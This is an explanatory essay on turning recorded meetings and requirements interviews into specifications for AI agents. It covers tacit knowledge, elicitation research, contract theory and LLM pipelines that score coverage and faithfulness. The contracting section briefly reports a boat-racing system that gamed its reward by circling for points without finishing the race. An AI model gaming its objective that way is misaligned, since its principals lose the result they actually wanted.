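# Turning spoken human deliberation into specifications for AI agents

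## What has to be carried from a discussion to an agent

People who hand a decision to someone else usually settle what they want by talking. Requirements analysts, staff officers and lawyers have long turned such talk into software requirements, military orders and contracts. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, have made this work more common, and a language model can now do much of the writing from a recording.

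Here, *deliberation* means talk in which one or more people work out what should be done and why. The *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. The *agent* is whoever acts on the instructions, meaning an AI system unless otherwise stated. A *specification* is a written statement of what the agent is to achieve and within what limits, which someone can use to check the agent's conduct.

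### An invented meeting about refunds

In this invented example, three colleagues at an online shop for kitchenware and food hampers meet to decide when their customer-service agent may give refunds without asking anyone. Renske runs customer service, Tom does the accounts and Ines manages the warehouse. They agree that the agent may refund orders of up to €100 within 30 days. Ines adds, "Not the hampers, obviously, unless they turn up, you know," and the other two nod, knowing that hampers sometimes arrive spoiled. Tom suggested the €100 limit, and nobody asks him why. All three remember the spring, when fraudsters claimed refunds on expensive mixers that they never sent back. Once the recorder is off, Renske says the agent should just refund people who have been customers for years.

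A language model turns the transcript into a three-line specification. The agent may refund orders of up to €100 within 30 days. Hampers are not refundable. The customer must send a photograph of the item.

There are five steps between the meeting and the customer. Someone says what they want, a recorder or note-taker captures it, a writer (human or model) puts it into a structured form, the agent interprets that form, and the agent acts. Things can go wrong in five ways, and the refund meeting has an example of each.

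| Failure | In the refund meeting | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Never said | The fraud behind the €100 ceiling | Ask the colleagues more questions |
| Said but not recorded | Renske's remark about long-standing customers | Check the transcript against people's memory |
| Dropped in structuring | Ines's "unless" | Look in the specification for each part of the transcript |
| Kept but misread | "30 days", which the colleagues count from delivery and the agent from the order | Watch what the agent does |
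| Added by the writer | The photograph | Look in the transcript for each line of the specification |

The missing reason is probably the most expensive omission. Five requests for €95 from the same address all satisfy the written rule, but an agent with the spring's history in its instructions would have had grounds to stop at the second or third. The categories also overlap. Ines never finished her sentence, so even a perfect transcript lacks the word "spoiled", and a writer who kept her "unless" would still have had to guess the rest.

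Anyone who has both the transcript and the specification can measure two of these failures. A requirement is a single statement of something a system must do or a condition it must meet. *Coverage* is the share of transcript segments reflected in at least one written requirement, and it falls when the writer drops something. *Faithfulness* is the share of written requirements supported by something in the transcript, and it falls when the writer adds something. A specification could score perfectly on both measures and still not mention the fraud.

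A low faithfulness score doesn't necessarily mean a requirement is bad, either. *Identifying tacit knowledge-based requirements* treats requirements that have no clear source in the interview records, but that the people concerned insist are necessary, as likely signs of unspoken knowledge of the field. The third line of the refund specification is a lucky recovery if the warehouse has always wanted photographs and an invention that will annoy customers if it hasn't, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

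### Knowledge that people do not put into words

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that bears on a decision but that people do not put into words, because they cannot, they take it for granted, or nobody asked. Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is mostly about knowledge that people cannot put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, though any description they can give would fit millions of others. On Polanyi's account, the cyclist relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and would fall off if she turned her full attention to the movements.

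Polanyi's point about teaching also applies to specifications. He argued that an instruction works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and to that extent the teacher has not defined what the pupil must do. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell them.

Polanyi's best-known sentence on tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension*, according to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*. Zappavigna (2007) objected that it rests on a weak model of language. Zappavigna's hypothesis is that speakers do articulate much of what they know through grammatical patterns they use without noticing, and that an interviewer who attends to those patterns can unpack them. If so, a transcript's exact wording is worth keeping even after someone has made a clean summary. Ines's "obviously" might be an example, since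 it marks where she assumes that the others know something.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks the subject stayed muddled for decades because people failed to distinguish three kinds of knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to know. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences". *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but in Collins's view it cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. The three kinds usually occur together and look the same to someone who lacks them. Collins's first study followed scientists learning to build a new type of laser.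 Much of what they lacked was merely relational, yet they still had to spend time with people who had it.

Better questions can draw out relational knowledge, such as the fraud and the spoiled hampers, "at least a bit at a time" in Collins's words. Somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit too, though often more by measurement than by asking. It is doubtful whether collective knowledge can be. Renske could judge all day whether one bruised pear makes a hamper "spoiled", or how much patience a customer of ten years deserves, without being able to write the rule. Collins claims only that no one can at present foresee collective knowledge becoming explicit. The physician Stephen Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, takes the argument to show that it can never become wholly explicit.

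Henry also has some evidence on how common each kind of knowledge is. He and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor, then played the film back to doctors and patients and asked what they had been thinking and doing. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things people had failed to notice during the visit. A few involved collective knowledge. One patient, for example, was satisfied because her doctor was much kinder than the last one, which presupposes a sense of what counts as kind in a doctor. These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to recover missing knowledge by asking, but interviews only turn up what people can report, so the count probably overstates the share of relational knowledge. Henry also applied Collins's categories to a study that was mostly complete before he read the book.

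AI systems may change where the line falls. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, credits deep learning and language models with the potential to keep up with changing human knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that access remains a problem, because the models draw on written records while experts at a research frontier form their judgement largely in conversation within closed groups. Their main example is a study in which Collins sent a fringe paper to gravitational-wave physicists, who all declined to follow it up although it looked professional. Collins compiled eight reasons. The physicists gave seven, including that they had never heard of the journal or the author. Collins added the eighth, that the physicists' training had steered their attention elsewhere from the start.

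If lack of access is the problem, recording the discussion solves part of it, and direct questions evidently got a lot of information from the physicists. But nobody in the group would have volunteered the effect of their own training, in a meeting or in an interview, so a recording would not have captured it.

### A requirements engineer's version

Gervasi and colleagues supplied a practical framework for requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone builds it. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi restate and extend it in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*. (*Elicitation* means drawing out what someone wants or knows through questions, observation or shared work.) The framework describes any unit of information by four properties. Information is *expressible* if the customer can put it into words, *articulated* if the customer has done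 so, *accessible* to a person who can use it in reasoning or action, and *relevant* if it matters to the project. One property does not guarantee another. Customers articulate irrelevant things at length, and something relevant that they have articulated may still be inaccessible to an analyst who does not know the jargon.

Ferrari and colleagues then write the case that interests them as a formula, in which *c* is the customer, *a* the analyst, *k* what the customer actually said and *k\** what lay behind it:

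```
tacit(k*) = relevant(k*) ∧ accessible_c(k*) ∧ ¬expressible_c(k*)
            ∧ articulated_c(k) ∧ ¬accessible_a(k*)
```

The customer knows something relevant but cannot express it properly, so they say something related and the analyst does not learn it. Ines's unfinished "unless" fits this description well enough. The fraud fits less well, since Tom could have explained it in a sentence. It is tacit only under the looser definition that Ferrari and colleagues also give, which covers knowledge that a customer has but does not pass on, for whatever reason.

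Those reasons call for different remedies. *Unknown knowns* (2011) lists four ways in which customers withhold knowledge: deliberately, for some advantage; accidentally, because they don't see its value; because they can't articulate it; and because they don't know they have it. Accidental withholding is easy to fix with a question. In an interview that Ferrari and colleagues conducted, an art historian wanted software for attributing paintings, and the analyst asked whether the pictures were in .jpg or .tiff. The customer asked if that was important, then replied that no digital archive existed. The question revealed this even though it wrongly assumed that the pictures were digitized. An unclear remark can prompt a useful question in the same way. Questions may not help when the withholding is deliberate, since someone with a reason to keep quiet can also decline to answer. Sometimes nobody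 in the discussion has the answer. When another of their customers described a smart elevator, neither the customer nor the analyst thought of safety certification, so further questions about the customer's wishes would not have produced the certification rules.

### Whether people can say why they decided

If an analyst later asks Tom why he chose €100, Tom will have an answer, but psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how reliable such answers are.

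Nisbett and Wilson (1977) took the pessimistic side in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and also asked them about it. In one, subjects agreed to a second round of electric shocks. Those given a poor justification (the experimenter was more or less curious) learned faster and showed weaker skin responses than those given a good one, apparently because they had decided that the shocks were not so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. In a second, people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing a steady heartbeat that they believed was their own. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but reported no less fear. In a third, subjects wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought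 a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often apply an everyday theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. The explanation is accurate only when the real influence was salient and plausible. Part of the evidence is thin because few of the studies gave correlations between what people reported and what they did. When Nisbett and Wilson asked the investigators for these correlations, only three could still supply them, and all were close to zero.

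Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted that verbal reports can be wrong and offered an account of when. People can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, which is where the errors come from. Reports made during a task therefore tend to be more reliable than reports made afterwards, and questions about particular events tend to get more reliable answers than "How did you do these tasks?" The content of an answer also helps show whether the subject remembered it. A subject who immediately names specific subgoals that are consistent with the other evidence has probably remembered them, whereas merely agreeing that he used subgoals shows little.

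The two positions are mostly compatible. Both predict unreliable reports when an interviewer asks afterwards about motives the person never had in mind, and both allow for accurate reports of things that stood out at the time. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) tested the difference in timing directly and found that reports made during decisions yielded more material than later ones, and more insight into the intermediate steps. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no empirical research programme continuing its work.

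A recording of the refund meeting is closer to a report made during the task than to an interview a week later, which is a good reason to record it. But colleagues in a meeting pick reasons that will win agreement, whereas a subject thinking aloud has nobody to persuade. Still, an agent may not need the true cause of a decision. Suppose Tom really took €100 from last year's policy and thinks of the fraud only when someone asks. He and the others would still stand by the fraud as a reason, and an agent that acted on it would probably do what they want.

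### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of *expert systems*, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement from stored knowledge, ran into these problems decades before language models. Turning the specialist's knowledge into formal statements proved harder than writing the program that reasoned with them. This became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, traces it to a 1977 paper by Edward Feigenbaum and judges that it persists after fifty years of effort.

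Allen argues that knowledge takes a definite form only when people express and defend it, and that the builders were wrong to treat experts as having finished rules in their heads that an interviewer had only to copy out. In Allen's system, the expert states what she accepts and denies, and a language model looks for combinations that seem incoherent. The expert then withdraws a statement, refines it, or rejects the objection, and only the conflicts she accepts enter the knowledge base. In a trial on PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing where data come from, one session revealed tensions that matched documented decisions by the standard's designers. One session on a well-documented standard is a modest test, and the method still depends on the model to notice the conflicts.

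In a transcript, things that people knew but didn't say look the same as things they had not yet decided. If the three colleagues never considered orders paid with a gift card, they have no view on them to report. An analyst who asks next week will get a new decision, perhaps from only one of them.

Builders of AI agents have run into the bottleneck again. In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) describe an agent they deployed to help bank managers review staff performance. A manager asked why one region had completed only 80% of its target. The agent repeated the 80%, added some figures on customer visits and products, and advised the team to improve them. The software had run without error, but its designers had never specified which causes lead to which results in that business. Experts asked how they connect the two tend to answer, "I just see the pattern". Yu and Zhao propose a structured way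 to elicit these links. The evidence for it so far is one pilot at a bank and preliminary observations.

### Why written instructions run out

Even principals who could articulate everything they know would write an incomplete specification. Economists and lawyers reached this result for contracts between people, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies it to AI. A *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's goal. People can hardly ever write one, because they cannot think of every contingency, thinking and drafting take effort, and some conditions are hard to describe clearly or impossible to verify afterwards. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more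 later or want a third party, such as a court, to fill it.

Most of these reasons also apply to the designer of an AI system, who specifies a reward function (a rule that scores the system's actions) instead of a payment. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled around the targets collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mismatches as routine and largely unavoidable, which limits how much a fuller specification can help. They also cite economists' work on jobs where the principal can measure only some of what matters. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, teach to the test, so it may be better to leave the measurable part out of the contract. A refund specification that scored the agent on reply speed, because speed is easy to log, would create the same problem.

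Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill in what they leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around one in her path because of an *implied term* that she will be penalized for breaking things, through lost money, a damaged reputation or embarrassment. A robot whose reward covers only boxes knocks the vase over. A general rule against disturbing things would not fix this, because the boxes might hold urgent medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred. They therefore conjecture that a robust solution needs some way for an AI system to consult the norms around it, as the worker does.

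That was in 2018, and the subject was reward functions. An agent built on a language model has absorbed many ordinary conventions from its training text, and it would probably infer that a customer who received a rotten hamper should get a refund. But it can't work out from those conventions what happened at the shop last spring. A specification may therefore most need to spell out the local terms, which colleagues are also most likely to skip because everyone in the room already knows them.

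Another practical suggestion from contract theory is to decide in advance who will settle cases the terms don't cover. The agent may ask its principal, or it may guess the missing requirement and carry on. Renske and her colleagues could have added a one-sentence instruction to refer anything odd to a person. But the agent would still have had to recognise what was odd, and five refunds of €95 look odd mainly to someone who remembers the mixers.

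## Requirements interviews: how unstated needs come out in talk

Requirements engineers interview people like Tom and Ines to find out what they leave unsaid. In the routine *LLMREI* (2025) describes, an analyst decides whom to interview and what to ask, then follows a fixed list of questions (a structured interview), lets the customer talk (an unstructured one) or does something in between. Afterwards the analyst writes up the requirements, and may go back with more questions. One common format is the *user story*: "As a [role], I want [action], so that [benefit]". For the shop's refund ceiling, the analyst could write "As the accountant, I want automatic refunds capped at €100", but would have to ask Tom what the benefit is.

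Requirements interviews depend heavily on follow-up questions that can't be prepared in advance. Interviewers have to think of them while taking in the answers, which *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) describes as a source of stress. Language models can now ask some of the questions, but *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that free-form chat often struggles to uncover implicit requirements.

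### Why Goguen and Linde distrusted interviews

Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, argued that even good interviewers miss tacit knowledge. One reason is that people can do things they can't describe, as with Polanyi's cyclist. Social scientists call this the *say-do problem*. Most people explain badly how they tie their shoelaces because they learned it by being shown, though a sailor, who has words for the parts of a knot, may do better. Goguen and Linde's advice was to avoid asking people to describe what they don't normally describe, or else "don't believe the answers". Easterbrook (2004) later used the shoelace question in lecture slides as an example of an unanswerable question.

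Another reason is that two people can sort things into different categories without noticing. Goguen and Linde cite a survey in which the interviewer asked whether the respondent was a Republican, a Democrat, an independent "or what". The respondent answered "As a person", then explained that they were one of Jehovah's Witnesses and looked to God's kingdom for government. An ordinary conversation could have explored that answer, but the survey had no category for it. In another case, office workers who wanted space to work together approved an architect's drawing of a tabletop extension, but they couldn't tell from the drawing what the extension would be like to use. Once it was built, its angle made it harder for them to look at documents together.

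Group sessions have the same problems, and people of lower status may also keep unpopular opinions to themselves. Goguen and Linde were harshest about the think-aloud reports that Ericsson and Simon defended. They argued that speech is always addressed to someone, and pointed to a student who said "excuse me, excuse me" while supposedly just voicing his thoughts on a logic problem. That seems right, and it applies to anyone talking near a recorder. They also inferred that the method must be flawed because researchers had used such reports to support a computer model of human problem solving that later fell out of favour. This argument is weaker, since people can fit a wrong theory to good data.

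They wanted analysts to study talk in its natural setting instead. Their best example comes from the linguist William Labov. Earlier researchers had put a black child alone with an adult, usually white, who asked the child to describe a toy. The researchers got a few hesitant words and concluded that such children had a language deficit. Labov told a class that a rabbit was shy and needed someone to talk to it, then left the children alone with the rabbit and a tape recorder. Their speech was fluent and far more complex. Workplaces have natural talk too. Photocopier repairers swap "war stories" that teach novices about faults the manuals leave out, although managers may think the repairers are wasting time.

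This is another reason to record the refund meeting itself. Goguen and Linde acknowledged two drawbacks to studying recorded talk. Transcribing and analysing it took a skilled person a very long time, so they recommended "zooming", which means starting with broad observation, moving on to interviews, and saving close analysis for the few problems that deserve it. Automatic transcription now saves much of that time, but interpreting the talk still takes work. The second drawback, which remains, is that nobody can observe people using a system that doesn't exist yet. The shop's past conversations would show how the three colleagues handle refunds, but not what they would want from an agent.

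The analyst has to talk to the client. Goguen and Linde called the process "necessarily conversational" because the client knows the business, the developers know what is technically possible, and somebody has to combine the two.

### How an ambiguous remark can reveal something unsaid

Ferrari and colleagues, who extended Gervasi's account of tacit knowledge, studied what happens in requirements interviews when the analyst is confused. Ferrari was the analyst in all 34 of their unstructured interviews. The customers were 11 experts in fields such as agronomy and art history and 7 software engineers, who brought ideas for products they wanted. Ferrari noted each remark that struck him as ambiguous. Using the recordings, he and his colleagues then isolated 232 fragments and sorted them by what had gone on in the analyst's mind.

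| Category | What happens to the analyst | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclarity | He can't interpret the remark, or can't square it with what he knows | An app should recolour a wall "taking light into account". The customer wanted to preserve the shading |
| Multiple understanding | More than one reading seems plausible | A dashboard should show members of parliament what is happening in "specific areas". The customer meant places, not topics |
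| Incorrect disambiguation | He settles on a single reading, which is wrong | Players of a fitness game "create" a character. The analyst thought they would pick one, but the customer meant that their exercise would shape it |
| Correct disambiguation | Only the right reading seems plausible | None observed, since the talk simply carries on. The illustration is someone who goes to "the bank" to open an account |

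One customer wanted an app to tell him how long he would have to wait for a bus. Then he asked for a mapping between the time left and the position of the bus. Ferrari understood the words but couldn't see what the position was for, because he thought the app was only about waiting time. When he asked, the customer explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because if it was stuck he might go to another street and take something else. In the formula given earlier, the remark about position is *k*, and the wish to get around the traffic, which the customer hadn't mentioned until then, is *k\**. Ferrari got to *k\** because *k* didn't fit with what he had understood so far.

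Sometimes the customer doesn't know the answer yet either. A physician wanted software to reduce unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. When asked for examples, he complained about family doctors who prescribe an antihistamine when the patient needs an antibiotic. Ferrari pointed out that this was a different problem. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said that reducing referrals wasn't the main objective and that the software should help family doctors recognise when a condition could be severe. He seems to have worked out his goal during the interview, so nobody could have found it by searching his earlier remarks.

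An analyst won't ask about a remark he has misread if the misreading makes sense to him. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change", because her daughter liked novelty in the movement. Ferrari, the analyst, took this to mean a change of frequency. That fitted everything else she had said, so he didn't ask, and she had no reason to think he had misunderstood. The mistake came out only because she later described the controls as "three in this direction, two in this direction". Otherwise the specification would have contained a wrong requirement, and someone checking it against the transcript would have found "something that can change" and might well have passed it.

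These silent misreadings made up 7% of the ambiguities with the experts and 1% with the software engineers. These figures include only the misreadings that were later discovered, and nobody can count the rest from the recordings alone.

Ferrari and colleagues state that the interviews "were not meant to be a rigorous empirical study" and that readers shouldn't generalise from the percentages. They judged that only 4% of the ambiguous fragments from experts, and 9% of those from software engineers, revealed nothing unsaid. But the same small group ran the interviews, developed the categories from the fragments and decided what counted as a revelation. The examples are convincing evidence that confusion can reveal something unsaid, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

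*Using Argumentation to Explain Ambiguity in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Elrakaiby, Ferrari and colleagues, 2017), a related paper on the same 232 fragments, reports that about half of the ambiguities can't be traced to a particular word, such as a pronoun or a vague term. They arise from the analyst's picture of the problem. The paper models this picture as a set of statements, the reasons for them and ways of carrying them out. A new remark can conflict with any of these or leave a gap. Suppose a customer requires a train to stop within five metres of detecting an obstacle. The sentence is clear, and it puzzles only someone who knows that a train at full speed needs hundreds of metres to stop. A program that searched transcripts for vague words would therefore miss about half of the ambiguities Ferrari noticed, and an analyst with different knowledge would probably have questioned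 different remarks.

### Listening again

If different people notice different things, it should help to have someone else listen to the recording. In *Interview Review* (2017), Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues tried this with ten interviews in which students played analyst and customer. Two of the researchers listened and noted every remark they would have asked about. For example, when one customer said that his app could "do quick text as well", the student analyst didn't ask about it, but a reviewer wanted to know what quick text was. Together, the analysts and reviewers found 82 ambiguities. The reviewers alone noticed 38 (46%), the analysts alone 23 (28%), and both noticed the other 21.

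The reviewers were much more experienced than the students, many of whom hadn't pressed their customers very hard, so the comparison makes the method look better than it is. In *Interview Review*, a second paper with the same main title, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) used students for every role. The 42 students, from two universities, held 21 interviews about ideas for mobile apps. The analyst from each interview then listened to the recording, as did a student who had played the customer in a different interview. Both were told to stop the recording wherever they would have asked something like "What is the purpose of this?" or "Do you mean A or B?"

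The analysts noticed about five ambiguities per interview at the time and another five when they listened again. The outsiders found between seven and eight, six of them new. In total, 68% of the ambiguities were found only in the review. This is a benefit of recording, because an analyst's notes contain only what the analyst thought worth writing down.

Only 5% of the ambiguities turned up in both reviews of the same interview. With so little overlap, a third listener would probably have found many more, which would have raised the 68%. The figure therefore doesn't show that analysts miss two thirds of what is there. There may be no fixed number of ambiguities to find, because different people think of different questions. The significance tests don't help much either, because they only check whether the average number of extra ambiguities is greater than zero. Since a count can't be negative,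 that is true as soon as anyone finds one.

Neither study showed that the extra questions were worth asking. Spoletini and colleagues left testing this to a later trial in companies. Some of the questions would surely have been trivial, and asking any of them requires a customer who is willing to talk again.

Reviewing also takes time. In the 2017 study, one reviewer spent 5 hours on 2 hours and 37 minutes of recordings, and the other spent more than 8 and a half. A start-up that the researchers consulted suspected that the method would be too expensive. A larger company was more interested, and the researchers heard a suggestion that a firm's own staff should review the recordings, to limit confidentiality problems. The researchers chose audio over video because customers may be uncomfortable in front of a camera. Without video, though, a reviewer may puzzle over something that a gesture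 or a sketch had already made clear.

### How much of the result comes from the customer

Analysts add to a customer's ideas as well as drawing them out. In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath (2022) tried to measure how much they add. They recruited 58 graduate students in software engineering as analysts and examined the work of 30. Debnath played a customer who wanted software to run a summer camp. He had studied about 50 user stories from an existing dataset, which represented the customer's initial ideas. Each analyst interviewed him for 15 minutes, spent two weeks on the recording, notes and mock-ups, and then interviewed him for another 15 minutes. Afterward, each analyst wrote 50 to 60 user stories without having seen Debnath's.

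Between 30% and 38% of the resulting stories contained only what was already in the brief. Between 54% and 63% were refinements, which added something within one of the brief's five broad topics, and 12% to 20% were on new topics. These are 95% confidence intervals for the average analyst. Individual analysts varied a lot, so the customer could have got quite different systems depending on whom he hired. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that customers and analysts "co-create" requirements.

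That is clearly true in one sense, since most of the stories contain something that wasn't in the brief. It is less clear where the additions came from. When the brief had no reasonable answer to a question, Debnath was free to improvise, so some of the "new" content may have come from the customer. The label "refinement" is also applied loosely. It covers a story about employees swapping shifts because the brief mentioned personnel. The researchers also acknowledge that anyone who ran out of material at 40 stories had a reason to invent ten more.

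New content in requirements written after an interview is weak evidence that the conversation created it, because analysts can evidently produce plenty of new requirements without a conversation. In a later stage of the experiment, the analysts looked at five or more similar apps and wrote another 20 stories each, without talking to the customer again. Between 28% and 42% of these stories were on topics that the analyst hadn't covered before, such as maps and directions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier rate of novelty, which was measured against the brief rather than the analyst's own earlier stories.

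The analysts seem to have both completed the customer's intent and distorted it. Sixteen of the 30 analysts added requirements about security or privacy, which the brief lacked. These look like completion, since most parents and camp managers would presumably want children's records kept safe, and customers often don't think to mention such things. But 16 analysts made the campers themselves users of the system, which the original idea had ruled out, and many young children don't have a phone. Some added ticket systems and search filters, which Ferrari and colleagues attribute to the analysts' background in computing.

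The change in emphasis may matter more than any of these. Customer administration, such as registering campers, took up 64% of the brief but on average only 26% of the analysts' stories, while communication rose from 15% to 32%. Both sets had roughly the same number of stories, so the analysts wrote less than half as many on the subject the customer cared about most. They may have been right to think more about the camp's employees, whose share of the stories almost tripled, but they had never spoken to an employee.

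The experiment can't settle the question, because nobody asked the customer which of the finished stories he accepted. Even his answers would have been limited evidence, since Debnath, who played the customer, was a researcher who had learned someone else's wishes and had no camp of his own. Ferrari and colleagues call for systematic validation, in which the people concerned confirm or reject each requirement. A real camp manager would probably reject user accounts for six-year-olds. She would be less likely to notice the change in emphasis, because each story about communication may be reasonable on its own and she can't object to registration stories that are missing. To catch that, someone would have to measure coverage, which nobody did in this study. Like the office workers with their table, she might also approve something she would have rejected after seeing it in use.

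## Language models that turn interview transcripts into requirements

A language model can write up the requirements after an interview and check them against the transcript. In the summer-camp experiment, such a check would have shown how much the analysts left out of what the customer said. Most published tests of these two tasks use models that were already old by late 2026 and interviews between students. The percentages they report are more out of date than the kinds of mistakes they describe.

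### From speaker turns to a map of goals

Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) describe one such pipeline in detail in *Generative Goal Modeling*. They collected 34 interviews from a graduate course. In each, one student interviewed another about a web application the interviewee used, such as an email service or a job-hunting site. The interviewee had the application open and narrated what they were doing and why. Afterwards, the interviewer listed the interviewee's goals, meaning things the system should achieve. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then did the same task in six steps.

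1. **Window.** The program gives the model four speaker turns at a time and moves forward by two, so that neighbouring windows overlap.
2. **Extraction.** A prompt asks for the goals in those turns. It tells the model to include only goals that it can trace to specific phrases.
3. **Tracing.** A second prompt asks which phrases each goal came from. In an interview about email, the goal of scheduling messages came from two people's turns. The interviewer had brought scheduling up again, and the interviewee ranked it second in importance.
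4. **Repetition.** The program repeats the extraction ten times, because the model may miss a goal in one run and catch it in the next.
5. **Clustering.** Ten runs produce many duplicates, such as "Get email from recruiters" and "Receive emails from recruiters". The program turns each goal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the goals whose numbers are close, and picks one goal at random from each group.
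6. **Goal model.** GPT-4o arranges the remaining goals in a graph that leads from broad goals to more specific ones. It may add two or three *implied goals* that nobody mentioned but that explain why the others matter. For the email interview it added organising and classifying incoming mail.

When GPT-4o received a whole transcript at once instead of using the window, it took most of its goals from the first 30% and the fewest from the last 10%. About 16% of the phrases it cited weren't in the transcript, compared with 6% when it used the window. A bias towards the beginning would be especially bad for a meeting like the one about refunds, where people may discuss options for half an hour and decide in the last five minutes.

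Clustering also loses goals, because the program picks one from each group and drops the rest. One group from an interview about programming tools contained pushing code to version control, editing text files and switching quickly between files. About a fifth of the groups mixed different goals like this.

### What GPT-4o found and missed

Sharfuddin and Breaux compared the two sets of goals by hand. GPT-4o found 173 of the interviewers' 249 goals (69.5%), plus 30 that the interviewers had overlooked. Sharfuddin and Breaux report that GPT-4o matched 62.0% of the goals that humans identified, but this seems to be 173 out of all 279 goals found by either GPT-4o or the interviewers.

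Some of the goals the interviewers listed weren't in the interviews. One interviewer listed searching for songs by title, although the interviewee had described searching by mood or keyword. Sharfuddin and Breaux identify only two such additions among the goals that GPT-4o missed, so most of the other missed goals were presumably in the transcript and the pipeline dropped them at some stage.

Tracing goals to their source phrases went better. Sharfuddin and Breaux checked the goals against the phrases and put the accuracy at 98.7%, with two goals that lacked evidence. One interviewee liked personalised playlists, and GPT-4o turned this into a goal of expressing appreciation for them. Another mentioned being unable to save or read posts offline, and GPT-4o wrote down the goal of doing so. Sharfuddin and Breaux count the second as an error because the interviewee described an obstacle, not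 a goal. An analyst might well have written the same thing, since people who mention an obstacle often want it removed.

The links in the goal model were the weakest part. A link means that one goal is a way of achieving another, which is the closest the pipeline comes to recording a reason. GPT-4o was right about 397 of 550 pairs (72.2%), while guessing would have got about half. In 35 cases it had the right pair of goals but reversed their order, putting the specific goal above the broad one.

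The two researchers had trouble agreeing on the links as well. On the first 50 pairs, their *kappa*, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.29. They then wrote four rules for deciding, tried another 50 pairs and reached 0.71.

GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is several generations behind the models of late 2026. A current model would probably miss fewer goals, but it would have the same difficulty identifying a reason nobody stated. In the refund meeting, the €100 limit belongs under the goal of stopping fraud. No window of four turns mentions fraud, so a model could only add it as an implied goal, and it might first propose a generic one such as controlling costs.

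### Calculating faithfulness and coverage

Sharfuddin and Breaux needed a second list of goals to compare with the first. Dente, Dalpiaz and Papotti (2026), in *Automated Alignment between Elicitation Interviews and Requirements*, compare user stories directly with the transcript. Let *S* be the set of stories and *C* the set of transcript segments, and let *y(c, s)* be 1 if segment *c* justifies story *s* and 0 otherwise. Then:

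```
faithfulness = |{ s ∈ S : y(c, s) = 1 for some c in C }| / |S|
coverage     = |{ c ∈ C : y(c, s) = 1 for some s in S }| / |C|
```

The vertical bars mean "the number of". Each segment consists of three consecutive speaker turns, and the next segment starts one turn later.

Suppose an analyst interviews Renske about refunds, divides the transcript into 40 segments, and writes 10 user stories. The transcript supports nine of the stories, but the tenth requires a photograph, which Renske never mentioned, so faithfulness is 9/10, or 0.9. If 18 of the 40 segments support at least one story, coverage is 18/40, or 0.45.

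A coverage of 0.45 may be fine if the other 22 segments are greetings and a story about Renske's holiday, but not if they are everything she said about spoiled hampers. For this reason, Dente and colleagues recommend using the measures only to compare sets of stories from the same interview. If a second analyst's stories covered 25 segments, it would be worth checking what the extra segments contain.

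Someone still has to decide whether each segment supports each story. Dente and colleagues wanted a language model to do this, and assembled 17 datasets. Fifteen were student projects, each with two role-played interviews. The other two were a public interview about a football association's web portal and a written description of a travel agency system. They labelled 1,283 segment–story pairs by hand, sampled from four of the datasets, and compared the models' answers with these labels.

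The best matcher, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, achieved an average *macro-F1* of 0.86. An F1 score combines *precision*, the share of claimed matches that are real, with *recall*, the share of real matches that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for matches and non-matches. As with GPT-4o, small pieces worked better than whole transcripts. Qwen3-32B scored 0.84 when it judged one pair at a time, but only 0.49 when it picked the supporting segments out of a long transcript.

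The 0.86 is hard to interpret because people disagree about the right answers. Three annotators judged the same 50 pairs and reached a Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two people) of only 0.47. This disagreement isn't surprising, because the models are prompted to judge whether "a knowledgeable reader could infer" the story from the segment, and readers differ in what they know and how much they are willing to infer.

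### Why the students scored lower

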